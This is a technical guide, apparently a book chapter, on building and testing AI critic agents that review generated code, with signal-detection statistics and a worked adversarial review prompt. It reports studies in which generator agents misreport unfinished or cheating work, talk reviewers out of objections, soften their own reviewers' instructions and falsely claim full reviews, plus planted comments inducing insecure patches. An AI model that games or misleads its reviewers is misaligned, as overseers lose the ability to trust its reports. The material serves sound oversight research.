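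Experiments with real code support the general pattern but not a fixed ceiling. In *What Moves the Ceiling on Automated Audit*, Dong (2026) had Claude Haiku 4.5 write short programs and kept 110 that passed the tests the model could see but failed hidden ones. A critic from another company, GPT-5.6 Terra, caught 10.7% of them in one reading and 30.0% in eight. Eight independent readings would have caught about 60%. The eighth reading still added 1.9 percentage points, so detection had slowed but not stopped. Over the eight readings, the critic also objected to 16.0% of 150 programs that had passed all the tests.

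An error that no critic catches may also reflect a problem with the test. In Dong's study, three different models missed 57 of the faulty programs in every reading. Two model raters judged that in 44 of them, the task description did not settle what the hidden tests required. The raters made these judgments after the results were in, and no human checked them, but the judgments are a reason to inspect errors that every critic misses before calling them blind spots.

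How much a rerun adds varies a lot. In *Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), models scanned the same code five times for security flaws. Of the 158 reference-list flaws they found, 134 appeared in all five scans. Only 14% of their other reports appeared in all five, and about half appeared in just one. So reruns mostly added reports that someone would still have to verify. In *SWR-Bench* (2025), one model reviewed real code changes five times. The reviews found only partly overlapping sets of defects, and merging several reviews caught more of them. Two or three runs on known errors will usually show a builder which case is closer to their own.

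### Discrimination and threshold

A critic can catch more errors either because it has got better at telling wrong work from correct work or because it objects more readily to everything. Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study perception, gives a way to measure these two effects separately.

The theory assumes that the critic, in effect, gives each output a score for how wrong it looks, and objects when the score passes a threshold *c*. Scores for correct and wrong outputs follow two bell curves of equal width, whose centres lie a distance *d*′ apart. Taking the width (the standard deviation) as the unit and the midpoint between the curves as zero, the wrong outputs centre on *d*′/2 and the correct ones on −*d*′/2. Let H be the detection rate, F the false-alarm rate, and z the function that converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so that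 z(0.5) = 0 and z(0.84) ≈ 1. Then

z(H) = *d*′/2 − *c*  and  z(F) = −*d*′/2 − *c*.

Subtracting the second equation from the first gives discrimination, and adding them gives the threshold:

*d*′ = z(H) − z(F)

*c* = −(z(H) + z(F)) / 2

A *d*′ of 0 means the critic objects to correct work as often as to wrong work. A high *c* means the critic needs a lot of apparent evidence before it objects, and a negative *c* means it objects readily.

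Suppose a neutral critic and an adversarial critic both review the same 1,000 outputs, of which 200 are wrong and 800 correct.

| | Neutral critic | Adversarial critic |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs flagged | 60 of 200 (30%) | 120 of 200 (60%) |
| Correct outputs flagged | 40 of 800 (5%) | 160 of 800 (20%) |
| z(H) | −0.52 | 0.25 |
| z(F) | −1.64 | −0.84 |
| *d*′ | 1.12 | 1.09 |
| *c* | 1.08 | 0.29 |

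The adversarial prompt doubled detection entirely by lowering the critic's threshold for objecting, without improving its ability to tell wrong outputs from correct ones (*d*′). If the neutral critic kept its *d*′ but objected as readily as the adversarial one, it would flag about 121 wrong outputs and 157 correct ones, nearly the same as the adversarial critic. A builder might get the same effect by asking the neutral critic for a score from 0 to 100 and lowering the cut-off.

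The adversarial prompt may still be worth using. It catches 60 more errors but raises 120 more false objections, a worthwhile trade if a missed error does more than twice as much harm as a false objection. Overall accuracy doesn't reflect this benefit because it weights both mistakes equally, so it falls from 82% to 76%. A prompt that actually improved discrimination might flag 120 wrong outputs and still only 40 correct ones, for a *d*′ of 1.90.

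*Beyond Accuracy* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar shift in threshold. Five models checked restaurant recommendations, half of which broke one of the user's requirements. The researchers varied the accompanying explanation of how the assistant had chosen each restaurant, and whether each customer review was labelled with the restaurant it described. Without labels, the checkers rejected 39% of the correct recommendations when there was no explanation, and 60% when an elaborate one claimed that the assistant had verified everything. They caught nearly all the errors in both cases. *c* fell from −0.94 to −1.58, while *d*′ went from 2.42 to 2.68. Accuracy dropped from 80% to 70%, which on its own would suggest that the checkers had become worse at telling correct recommendations from incorrect ones.

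Dong also reports a change in the opposite direction. GPT-5.6 Terra reviewed programs that each carried out one step of a scientific problem, but the task text opened with the whole problem, and the critic sometimes objected that a program didn't solve all of it. After Dong rewrote the text around the single step, the critic's flags on correct programs fell from 68.7% to 36.0%, and its detection rate fell from 87.7% to 72.8%. These rates give a *d*′ that rose from about 0.67 to 0.97, which means the critic got better at telling wrong programs from correct ones even though it caught fewer errors.

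Both formulas fail at rates of 0% and 100%, where z is infinite. The usual remedy is to add 0.5 to each count before computing the rates, as *A Universal Cliff and a Design Fingerprint* (2026) does for defect detection by language models. A critic that flags all 20 wrong outputs then gets a rate of (20 + 0.5) / (20 + 1), or 97.6%. Near these extremes, *d*′ depends heavily on a few outputs, so the small rise in *Beyond Accuracy* shouldn't count as an improvement. Even with the 1,000 outputs in the table, the neutral critic's *d*′ has a 95% margin of error of about ±0.23.

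Calculating *d*′ this way also assumes that the two curves are equally wide. If wrong outputs vary more than correct ones in how suspicious they look, moving the threshold alone can change *d*′. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (2026) recommends a version of the model that allows unequal widths. Fitting that version requires graded scores from the critic, because a single pair of rates isn't enough to determine the shape of the curves.

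### A test protocol

Most of the wrong outputs in a test should be the generator's own errors, from tasks like those the system will handle. If the system already runs tests, only errors that pass them should count, as in Dong's study, because the critic is there to catch what those tests miss. Errors taken from another model can make a critic look better than it is. In *Hard2Verify* (2025), GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 checked mathematical solutions written by different models, and all three spotted errors more easily in the work of the weakest, Claude Sonnet 4.

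Planted errors are still useful because their location is known and a builder can make enough of a rare kind to test. The unaltered version of the same work serves as a matching correct example. But planted errors may be easier to spot than the generator's own, so the two detection rates should be reported in separate columns.

The test also needs plenty of correct outputs from the same generator and tasks, and someone should read every objection to them. In one of Dong's experiments, the critic objected to 12 of 74 scientific reports that were meant to be correct. Eight of those objections pointed to real defects that Dong had accidentally introduced when building the test, so it would have been wrong to count them as false alarms.

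Objections to wrong outputs need reading too, because a critic can reject a wrong output for a bad reason. A critic that flags 20% of correct outputs should also flag about 20% of the wrong outputs whose errors it misses, and those objections won't help anyone fix the errors. *Beyond Accuracy* reports that 98.1% of rejections named the requirement that the recommendation had broken. A builder can report a stricter detection rate, which counts only rejections that identify the actual error, next to the ordinary one.

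A builder should test several wordings of both the neutral and the adversarial prompt, because a difference between just one of each could come from an accident of phrasing. The builder can then check whether the two kinds differ by more than the wordings within each kind do. The final wording should be chosen on one set of tasks and measured on another, because luck probably inflates the best score among several prompts a little.

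Every prompt should get the same model, material and number of runs, and a similar limit on reasoning. Adversarial prompts may lead to longer reviews, and in Dong's experiment repetition alone nearly tripled the detection rate. If the adversarial critic uses twice as many tokens, the fair comparison is with a neutral critic that runs twice.

The critic should review the same outputs under every prompt, so that a builder can compare the verdicts one by one. In the 1,000-output example, the adversarial critic might catch 75 errors that the neutral one misses and miss 15 that the neutral one catches, for a net gain of 60. McNemar's test, a standard test for paired yes-or-no results, uses only those 90 disagreements. It calculates how likely a split at least this uneven would be if both prompts were equally likely to catch an error. The same comparison on the correct outputs shows whether false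 alarms rose.

Several outputs from one task are not independent evidence, though, because a critic that misunderstands the task may misjudge all of them. *We Fixed the Scorer First* (Kwon, 2026) compared four review arrangements on the same eight cases, and a result on planted defects did not hold after correcting for this clustering. Margins of error should therefore come from resampling whole tasks, and fifty tasks with two outputs each will usually be more informative than ten tasks with ten outputs each.

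## Deciding what the critic sees and who instructs it

Before anyone writes the critic's prompt, a builder decides what the critic will see and who will write its instructions. These choices determine which errors the critic can notice. The critic can work in the generator's conversation or in a new session, with or without the task's requirements, and with or without the generator's summary of what it did. In some systems, the generator writes the critic's instructions.

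### Same reply, later turn or new session

The simplest critic is the generator itself, asked in a follow-up message to rate its own work. This needs no extra software and takes little extra computation, because the provider can reuse what it has already computed for the conversation.

Khullar and colleagues measured how much this convenience reduces accuracy. They had ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI rate work in the reply that produced it, in a later turn or in a new context, on the same scale each time. The new context served as the baseline, and its prompt referred to "a proposed code patch" without naming an author. The coding tasks came from SWE-bench, a set of real software issues with tests that check whether a patch works. The researchers chose issues that a weaker model had failed to solve, so that wrong patches would be plausible.

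AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that the critic rates a randomly chosen correct patch above a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. When GPT-5 rated its own patches, the AUROC was 0.99 in the new context, 0.92 in the later turn and 0.89 in the same reply. Out of 100 such pairs, GPT-5 would therefore put about 1 in the wrong order in the new context, 8 in the later turn and 11 in the same reply.

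AUROC doesn't depend on the approval threshold, so the drop means that GPT-5 was worse at telling correct patches from wrong ones, not just more lenient. If the ratings of correct and wrong patches followed normal distributions with equal variance, as in the standard signal detection model, the three values would correspond to a *d*′ of about 3.3, 2.0 and 1.7. Requiring a higher rating for approval would not restore the lost accuracy, because GPT-5 had raised its ratings of wrong patches more than those of correct ones, which brought the two groups closer together. Missing knowledge can't explain this, since the same model separated the patches almost perfectly in a new context.

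Some of the shifts were large enough to reverse a decision. In one test, the researchers planted fake maintainer comments in the code, which led models to write insecure patches. In one setting, self-attribution bias made a critic five times as likely to approve such a patch. In a simulated office, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new context, but 0 when the leak was its own earlier action. Reversals in the opposite direction were five to ten times less common.

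Stating authorship outright had little effect. In the new context, a model's average ratings of insecure patches typically differed by no more than half a point out of 10, whether the prompt attributed the patch to that model, to another model or to nobody. The bias appeared when the structure of the conversation implied authorship. Instructions such as "judge this fairly" and "objectively judge this" also changed little, but the researchers tried them only in the new context, so they might still have an effect in a shared conversation. Increasing Claude Sonnet 4's reasoning budget did not consistently reduce its bias on the insecure patches.

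### Why stored examples overrate a follow-up critic

Testing a follow-up critic on an archive of old solutions with known outcomes, each pasted into the conversation as though the model had just written it, can overstate the critic's accuracy. Khullar and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4 rate GPT-5's patches in the two formats that had lowered GPT-5's accuracy on its own patches, and the AUROC was 0.99 in both. The formats lowered accuracy when the model had written the patches itself, which is the situation a follow-up critic faces in use. The archive test would therefore make the critic look nearly perfect. It would also suggest the wrong cut-off, because a rule that rejects every patch rated below 6 lets more errors through when wrong patches get higher ratings.

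That comparison changes both the critic's model and the origin of the work, so on its own it could reflect a difference between GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4. But the researchers also had the models rate one another's patches, and the inflated ratings occurred mostly when a model rated its own. They suspect that models somehow recognise their own answers. However, the bias can also appear with stored examples, as it did in 200 computer-use scenarios, such as handling a phishing email, that the tested models had not produced.

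A follow-up critic therefore needs an on-policy test, in which the model produces the work live and then receives the review request in the same conversation. A critic in a fresh context is easier to test because it also reads the work as pasted text in actual use, so stored outputs from the same generator are realistic test inputs.

### How much a new session buys

A fresh context removes one source of leniency but not the critic's other weaknesses, so the 0.99 in the new context should not be expected elsewhere. In *Frozen Judges, Moving Agents* (Li, 2026), three judge models assessed patches from 35 coding agents on 250 SWE-bench issues without seeing the agents' conversations. For a typical agent, GPT-6 Sol accepted 40% of the patches that failed the tests, and GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.5 Flash each accepted about 66%. Li's agents could run code before submitting, so their remaining errors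 may have been subtler than those in the other study's single-step patches.

The size of the benefit also varies. Song tested critics on planted errors and found only a small, statistically insignificant advantage for a fresh context, in a comparison that also withheld the original request. Khullar and colleagues used short conversations, so it is still unclear whether the bias grows or fades over the hundreds of steps in a long coding session.

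Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) studied a setting closer to ordinary agent work in *Rethinking Verification in Agent Harnesses*, comparing 17 ways of adding checks to coding agents built on seven models. Some designs sent the agent back to recheck its own work when it tried to finish, and others gave the work to a critic in a fresh context. On command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench, the recheck designs raised the share of solved tasks by an average of 0.7 to 6.0 percentage points, while the critic designs raised it by 5.9 to 9.5. On SWE-bench tasks, rechecking changed the share by −0.5 to 6.2 points and a critic raised it by 3.9 to 6.6, so the best recheck design did about as well as the best critic design.

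The rechecks that rejected the agent's first attempt to finish raised total cost by roughly half or more, while the separate critic added at most 25%. But the critic was always Qwen3.7-Plus, a different model from any of the generators and cheaper than most of them. The critic's advantage may therefore come partly from the change of model, and its low added cost partly from that model's price.

A new session can still contain the drafting conversation. In Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, a reviewer may run as a fork, which starts with a copy of the existing conversation. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026) notes that this mode is on by default and advises users to check the reviewer's opening output for signs that the drafting conversation is in its context. Logging and reading the full text of the critic's first request is a more reliable check.

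### With or without the requirements

A new session removes the conversation, but the critic could still be given the generator's instructions. Withholding them would prevent the misleading heading on the shop's ticket from influencing the critic. The critic would also have to work out what the function does from the code alone, and might notice oddities that a reader with firm expectations would miss.

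A critic that is not shown the requirements can still find a crash or a security hole, but it cannot detect that the generator misread a requirement. The generator's own tests are based on the same misreading, so nothing checks for these errors.

One of Zhang and colleagues' cases shows why a critic may need to see the requirements. An agent rewrote a COBOL program in Python, and its own checks of valid and invalid transactions passed. The critic tried a calculation with a negative result and found that the Python program wrote a minus sign, which COBOL's unsigned field omits. The minus sign would look right to anyone who didn't know the required record format.

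A critic that judges correctness needs the requirements, but the builder can choose their form. If the ticket is ambiguous, giving the critic a copy passes on the ambiguity. The shop's published return policy, which gives customers 30 days from receiving the item, could help the critic see that the ticket's heading is misleading. A plan or restatement by the generator is a poor substitute because it already contains the generator's reading. The builder can also separate requirements for the result from advice on how to work. An instruction such as "keep the session short" matters only to the generator.

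The order in which the critic sees the material also matters. It can read the requirements first and, before it sees the work, write down what a correct result must do, with a few concrete cases. For the shop, one case might be an item that arrives on day 7 and that the customer returns on day 33, which the function should accept. Konstantinou and colleagues compared tests written with and without sight of the faulty code, and their results support this order.

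Splitting the review into two calls can combine the benefits of withholding and supplying the requirements. The first call gets only the code and describes what it does, such as "accepts returns up to 30 days after the order date". The second compares that description with the rule. A mismatch is much easier to see between two short sentences than between a rule and a tidy function with passing tests. This benefit is inferred from the causes of agreement, so a builder should test the arrangement before relying on it. The first call could also misdescribe the code, so the comparison can't replace a review of the code.

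### With or without the generator's account

The generator's summary helps a critic navigate a large change, but it also includes the generator's interpretation of the task and its opinion of the result. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (April 2026), Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research describes agents that presented their unfinished work or cheating so favourably that reviewer agents believed them. This occasionally happened even when he had told the reviewer to look for that exact kind of cheating. A reviewer's assessment could also be a poor measure of real progress, partly because runs in which the agent cheated accomplished less but looked better.

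The generator could also persuade the reviewer after the review. When a reviewer pointed out missing work, the generator often replied that it had left the work for later, or that time was short, even though nobody had set a time limit. Reviewers often accepted these excuses. The generator's replies are therefore part of what the critic sees, and a second round of review can undo a correct first one.

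Greenblatt's account is one researcher's experience, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6, and gives no detection rates. He often ran these models for long periods without supervision on very hard tasks, which he notes probably made the problems more common and more visible. On fairly straightforward work, he got a reasonable picture by asking for a critical review and telling the reviewer not to trust existing descriptions.

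Later measurements on newer models support part of this account. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) asked twelve models, including Claude Opus 5, Claude Fable 5 and three versions of GPT-5.6, to review collections of files small enough to fit in their context. In 67.9% of 1,140 runs, the agent left at least one file entirely unread, even though a single distinctive line was enough to count as reading it. In 80.4% of those incomplete runs, the final report claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap. The study used only five scenarios, all designed to be demanding, so the rates don't carry over to everyday tasks. Anthropic stated in September 2026 that its newer Mythos 5.1 is less likely than previous models to falsely claim it has completed a task, but this is the company's own assessment.

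The agents in that study were reviewers, so a critic's claim to have checked everything deserves the same caution. Runs that falsely claimed full coverage missed 58.2% of the planted defects, compared with 32.4% in runs that opened every file. A program can check the files a critic claims to have read against the log of files it opened.

It is less clear how often an unreliable account misleads a critic. Li randomly showed or withheld an agent's final message alongside its patch and found that showing the message did not, on average, increase the acceptance of failing patches. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, had weaker models judge stronger models' solutions to programming problems and grid puzzles. Judges that also read the stronger model's defence of its solution agreed with the solution more often, whether it was right or wrong.

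Two differences may reconcile these results. A final message mostly reports what the agent did, while a defence argues that the answer is right. Li's judges could also see the whole patch, whereas a reviewer of a project that took many hours can't check everything and has to rely on the description. If the second difference is the reason, a summary is most dangerous on large projects, which is also where a critic would find it most useful.

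Zhang and colleagues varied what the critic saw. Every critic had the task, the agent's changes and access to the working system, and half also had the trajectory, the full record of the agent's steps. Separately, some critics worked from the task requirements alone, which the researchers call task-first review, and others also examined the agent's assumptions and claims. The table gives the average gain in solved tasks, in percentage points.

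| What the critic read | What guided its checks | Terminal-Bench | SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task and changes | Requirements | +6.9 | +6.6 |
| Task and changes | Requirements and the agent's claims | +5.9 | +5.1 |
| Task, changes and trajectory | Requirements | +9.5 | +3.9 |
| Task, changes and trajectory | Requirements and the agent's claims | +8.4 | +6.1 |

Showing the critic the trajectory helped on Terminal-Bench but not consistently on SWE-bench, and it raised the critic's cost by 29% to 43% on these two coding benchmarks. In a third set of tasks, which involved visual products such as games, human raters preferred the results of critics that had seen only the task and changes. The researchers therefore recommend showing only the task and changes by default. Working from the requirements alone did better in three of the four comparisons, but the differences are small.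 The Terminal-Bench part had only 31 tasks, so one task changes the score by about three points.

A trajectory contains the commands the agent ran, their output, and the agent's remarks about them. A critic needs the commands and output as evidence to check claims about the process, such as "I ran the full test suite", which the finished code can't confirm. The remarks are claims, and a program can remove most of them before the review. Code comments and change descriptions also contain claims, but removing them is harder to justify if the generator had to deliver them.

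### Who writes the critic's instructions

Many coding agents can launch other agents, so a generator can arrange its own review. Greenblatt found that generators sometimes gave these reviewers instructions that made the reviews much less serious or critical. He tentatively attributes this to a general tendency to downplay problems, and does not suggest that the models deliberately sabotaged the review. The shop's agent might write, "Please confirm that the return window, counted from the order date, works as intended. All tests pass." The reviewer can't see the old conversation, but this request gives it the misreading, the test result and the expected verdict.

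Smyth and colleagues' results on newer models concern the accuracy of reports, so they don't show whether generators still soften their reviewers' instructions. Either way, a designer can easily remove the risk by writing the critic's instructions once and having a program send them with every review. The generator can still signal that its work is ready, but it should not add its own text or choose which files to pass on. The program can take the requirements from the original ticket and the changes from version control.

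In *GameLogicBench* (2026), a benchmark for agents that program video games, one agent builds the test tasks and another reviews them under fixed instructions. The reviewer may not read the builder's construction notes or the reasoning sections of its plan, and it must rerun every measurement itself. The stated reason is that the builder's reported figures had disagreed with measured ones more than once. The reviewer only recommends a verdict, and a person decides whether the task enters the collection.

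Control over the instructions matters partly because critics tend to miss problems they aren't asked about. In one of Greenblatt's cases, an agent wrote a set of multi-step questions but included the answer to a middle step in the question itself. When he asked to see some of the data, the agent showed him a neat sample without mentioning the flaw, but it named the flaw at once when he asked whether there were any issues. Reviewers were also much more likely to report cheating when he told them what type to look for.

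*Critical or Compliant?* (2025) measured a similar effect in models that checked written chains of reasoning. The models detected 31% of the chains with a missing step when given a generic prompt, and 79% when the prompt listed the types of error. The false-alarm rate was 20% in both cases. These rates give a *d*′ of about 0.35 for the generic prompt and 1.65 for the list, so the list improved discrimination. With a prompt aimed only at missing steps, the models detected 90%, but false alarms rose to 50%, which gives a *d*′ of about 1.28, lower than with the list. The choice of prompt made little difference for contradictions and invented facts. A generator that writes its own critic's prompt can therefore weaken the review by leaving out the type of error it has made.

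Fixed instructions give little protection if the generator can change them or filter the critic's report. The file containing the critic's instructions often sits in the same project folder as the code, so the generator should not have permission to edit it. The critic's report should go straight to the system's record or to a person, with a copy to the generator. The *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* recommends keeping the reviewer's disagreements visible in the record. It also warns that some permission settings of the main session override the reviewer's, so a reviewer meant to be read-only may be able to change the work.

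### A decision procedure

1. Start the critic in a new session and read its first request in full. If cost or software rules this out, test the follow-up critic on work that the model has just produced in the same conversation.
2. Supply the requirements in their original wording, together with the document they came from if there is one. Withhold them only from a separate call that describes what the work does.
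3. Have the critic write down what a correct result must do, with a few concrete cases, before it sees the work.
4. Pass on the work itself, and add the log of commands and output if the critic has to check what the generator did. Leave out the generator's summary, its replies to objections and any earlier audit, which can sway a later critic. If the work is too large to review without a summary, show it after the critic has recorded its own findings, as a list of claims to check.
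5. Keep the critic's instructions in a file that the generator can't edit, and have a program assemble the material. Name the types of error that matter in this kind of work.
6. Send the critic's report to a record that the generator can't rewrite.

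## Writing an adversarial critic prompt

The critic of the shop's code now works in a new session, where a program sends it the ticket, the shop's published return policy, the code and the agent's two tests. A new session makes the critic independent but, as lecture slides from UT Austin point out, not automatically smarter, so its instructions still matter. The builder starts with a neutral one:

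> Check whether this code is correct.

Longer versions of this request often have the same weakness. A verifier prompt in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) casts the model as a "meticulous and critical logic expert" and has it go through every step of a solution. But the model must return "correct" if it finds no contradiction with the problem, so a careless search that finds nothing ends in approval.

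Seven changes turn the neutral request into an adversarial prompt. Each is meant to affect what the critic searches for, who carries the burden of proof, or how readily the critic objects. The wording is an example, and a builder should test it on real errors before using it.

### Asking for faults

> Find reasons why this code may be wrong. Report every fault that breaks a stated requirement, however minor, and nothing else.

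A critic that checks whether the code is correct can stop once it has seen a sensible date comparison and two passing tests, but one that must find a reason the code is wrong has to look for a customer the function would handle incorrectly.

The request also makes the critic more likely to object, even when nothing is wrong. Anthropic's *best practices* for its coding agent, Claude Code, warn that a reviewer asked to find gaps will usually report some even in sound work, and that fixing them all leads to needless code and tests for impossible cases. The guide recommends reporting only problems with correctness or stated requirements, so the prompt excludes everything else.

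The word "may" matters because nobody yet knows whether the code is wrong. In a critique prompt from *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search* (2026), the critic learns that a student's answer is definitely wrong and lists up to five places where the reasoning might first have failed. That works there, where the critic also gets a correct solution for comparison. In the shop's system, the same statement would be false whenever the code was right, and would lead the critic to invent a fault.

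### Changing the default verdict

> Find reasons this code may be wrong. Report every fault that breaks a stated requirement, however minor, and nothing else. Your verdict is "not shown correct" unless the evidence shows that the code meets the requirements.

Under the neutral request, an unsure critic can approve the code because it has found nothing definite against it. With the new sentence, the critic needs positive evidence that the code is correct before approving it. On its own, this change probably lowers the critic's threshold for objecting without making it better at telling wrong code from correct code.

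The standard may be impossible to meet literally, since a short review can rarely prove a program correct. A critic can also be too strict in practice. *ProofCouncil* (2026) describes a system of agents for open mathematical problems. Its critic helped keep out wrong solutions on almost all problems, but on one it rejected the solution at every stage, while human referees judged the final version correct apart from minor revisions. The default verdict may not have caused this, but it would make such failures more likely.

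The builder therefore has to define how much evidence is enough. Elasky and colleagues required their judge to have a specific input and a trace showing the wrong output before calling a program incorrect, and to verify the output on at least one non-trivial example before calling it correct. One example would not be enough for the shop, because the faulty function gives the right answer for most returns. A better standard is to require the code to give the right result in every case on a list the critic writes before seeing the code.

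The system also needs a separate response to "not shown correct", such as running more tests or asking a person. If it sends the code straight back for repair, the generator may rewrite a correct function.

### Naming the kinds of error

The builder then adds a list to the instructions:

> Look for misread requirements, including the point a period is measured from; errors at the last value a rule allows; failures on missing or unusual inputs; tests that repeat an assumption in the code; and any other fault. Some of these may not apply.

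The list changes what the critic searches for and can considerably improve detection of some kinds of error. Good entries come from the generator's past failures and from requirements that experienced reviewers know but nobody has written in the ticket. *Custom Code Review rules for Codex* (Srikanth, 2026) gives examples such as keeping customer data out of logs and not renaming something that another service depends on. A project can store these rules in a file that OpenAI's Codex reviewer reads.

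A critic may treat the list as complete, or report something under every entry just because it is listed. The last two items in the wording are meant to counter these tendencies. The builder may also write the answer into the list. "Check that the window starts on the delivery date" would catch the shop's bug, but only because someone had already found it, and it wouldn't help with the next misreading. Entries should describe a kind of error, and the builder should measure their effect on tasks other than those used to write them.

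### Working out the expected results first

This change needs a separate message, which the program sends with the ticket and the policy but without the code:

> List what correct code must do, and quote the sentence each requirement comes from. If the ticket and the policy conflict, follow the policy. If a sentence can be read more than one way, list each reading and choose the one the documents best support. Then work out the correct result for at least five cases, including some where the readings give different results.

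One useful case is the kind of return that the shop wrongly refused. A customer orders an item on 1 March, receives it on 8 March and wants to return it on 3 April. The return is too late if the window starts at the order date, but in time if it starts at delivery. The critic now looks for places where the code disagrees with results it worked out without the code.

Telling the critic to work out the requirements before it considers the code only works if the program withholds the code until the critic has listed them. A language model takes in its whole input before it starts to write, so code in the same message can still influence the requirements. The program should also save the critic's list, so that any later change to fit the code is visible.

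The critic can still misread the policy. If it overlooks the delivery-date reading, its cases will match the code and make a wrong approval look well supported. It can also invent a requirement, such as unopened packaging, and reject correct code for breaking it. Quoting the source of each requirement makes invented ones easier to spot.

The prompt includes a rule about conflicting documents because the critic could otherwise excuse the error on the grounds that the task is ambiguous. Elasky and colleagues' judge prompt counts any reasonable interpretation of the problem as correct. This may be fair for a vaguely described programming puzzle, but in the shop it could lead the critic to accept code that follows the ticket's misleading heading.

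### Refusing claims as evidence

The message that comes with the code gets another paragraph:

> Comments, change descriptions, statements that the code works, and the author's tests, even if they pass, are all the author's claims. Do not count any of them as evidence that the code meets the requirements.

This raises the burden of proof for approval and, in the shop's case, removes the critic's main reason to approve. The agent's second test passes because it contains the same mistake as the code. It checks that the function refuses a return 31 days after the order, but if the parcel took two days to arrive, the customer has had the item for only 29 days and the policy allows the return.

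Elasky and colleagues similarly instructed the judge to treat the author's defence of its code as potentially biased and to trace the disputed input for itself. In *ProofCouncil*, a critic accepted an incorrect proof that relied on a technical claim the cited references did not establish. A critic that opened those references and looked for the claim might have caught the gap.

The instruction can backfire if the critic treats every claim as false. A comment may describe the code accurately, and a failing test is still evidence of a problem. The critic should also be free to use logs that the system recorded. If it can neither run code nor see those logs, it may be unable to confirm anything.

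### Requiring a location and a checkable reason

> For each defect, give the file and line, the requirement it breaks, an input that shows the problem, the result the code gives and the correct result. If you cannot do this, list the point as a concern instead.

The earlier changes made it harder to approve the code. This one gives the critic a burden of proof too, which should make it less ready to object on vague grounds. An objection to the shop's function could then read:

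> The error is in returns.py, line 12. The policy allows returns "within 30 days of receiving" the item. If a customer orders an item on 1 March, receives it on 8 March and requests a return on 3 April, the code refuses the return because 33 days have passed since the order. It should accept, because the customer has had the item for 26 days.

Published prompts contain weaker versions of this requirement. The review prompt in OpenAI's *Build Code Review with the Codex SDK* calls for a short explanation with the affected file and line range. In *A Privileged Teacher That Only Scores Cannot Search*, the critic has to copy up to ten words from where the error occurs. A program can check that the quoted words appear in the work, but not that they are wrong.

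Qiu and Gill (2026), in *Adversarial Review*, tested a related rule on 100 real code changes. One agent reviewed each change, and a second agent audited the review. At first, the auditor could only agree or disagree. In one case it raised a real problem, then gave in when the reviewer replied confidently without citing any code. Qiu and Gill rewrote the prompts so that the auditor had to either cite code that contradicted the review or label its objection a concern. The reviewer had to answer a concern with code that confirmed or refuted the bug.

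They scored the reviews with F1, which balances the share of the agents' comments that matched human reviewers' comments against the share of human comments that the agents found. F1 rose from 0.457 to 0.533, while a single reviewer with no auditor scored 0.495. Qiu and Gill designed the rule after studying failures on the same benchmark, so the gain might be smaller on new code. Their auditor checked another agent's review, whereas the shop's critic checks the generator's work directly.

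A specific objection can still be false. *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill* (2026) describes a reviewer that based its critique of a chess puzzle solution on an unjustified formula, which gave 42 when the correct answer was 38. A critic can likewise invent a plausible trace of the code, so someone or something has to check its objections. *Refute-or-Promote* (Agarwal, 2026), for example, uses other agents to try to disprove reports of software bugs.

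The requirement can also suppress true objections, because a missing feature has no line number and a fault that depends on the timing of two requests may be hard to reproduce. For a missing feature, the critic can name the unmet requirement and the place where the code should have been. The critic can put other suspicions in the separate list of concerns, where they stay visible but don't decide the verdict.

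### Allowing "no defect found"

A critic that may only list faults cannot report that code is sound. The last change allows it to, which should make it less likely to object. But the critic must also describe how it searched for faults, because an approval can be well written without any real checking behind it. In *Reviewer Capability Governs Rejection Targeting, Not Repair Skill*, the weakest reviewer sometimes restated a solution in polished language and declared it correct. For one mathematics problem, it endorsed an answer of 6 when the reference answer was 133.

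With this change, the instructions that accompany the code read in full:

> Find reasons why this code may be wrong. Report every defect that breaks a stated requirement, however minor, and nothing else.
>
> Look for misread requirements, including what a period is measured from; mistakes at the last value a rule allows; missing or unusual inputs; tests that repeat an assumption in the code; and any other defect. Some of these may not apply.
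>
> Treat comments, change descriptions, statements that the code works and the author's tests, even passing ones, as the author's claims, not as evidence that the code meets the requirements.
>
> For each defect, give the file and line, the requirement it breaks, an input that shows the problem, the code's result and the correct result. If you cannot do this, list the point as a concern instead.
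>
> End with one verdict:
>
> - **Defect found**, if you listed any defect.
> - **No defect found**, if the code gives the correct result in every case you worked out earlier and you have looked for each kind of defect above. State the result for each case and where you looked.
> - **Not shown correct**, otherwise. State what you could not check.

The third verdict is still the default, and finding no fault no longer justifies approval unless the critic has finished the search. The critic could claim a search it never made, as many reviewers in Smyth and colleagues' study did. If the critic can run code, a program can compare the cases the critic lists with the log of what it ran. Otherwise, a person can at least check a few of the cases by hand.

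### How Anthropic tuned its evaluator

Anthropic's March 2026 account of its evaluator agent shows how such a prompt can develop through use. The early evaluator reasoned its way to approving work with real problems, tested superficially, and missed unusual cases. The engineer searched its logs for decisions that differed from the engineer's own judgment and revised the prompt to address them. The grading seemed reasonable only after several rounds of revision.

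In the shop example, the log might show that the critic noticed the missing delivery date but dismissed it because most parcels arrive within a day or two. The phrase "however minor" in the worked prompt is meant to prevent this kind of reasoning. The log is more useful than the verdict alone because a critic that dismissed a fault needs a different correction from one that never noticed it. The method makes one person's judgment the standard, though, so the evaluator may learn to overlook what that person overlooks.

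Anthropic's engineer also used graded examples for one evaluator and hard thresholds for another. The examples, which included detailed score breakdowns, aligned the evaluator of visual designs with the engineer's taste and reduced drift in its scores. The thresholds kept the evaluator of complete applications from letting an attractive design make up for broken functions. That evaluator could still reason its way to a higher score for a broken function, so thresholds can't replace careful grading.

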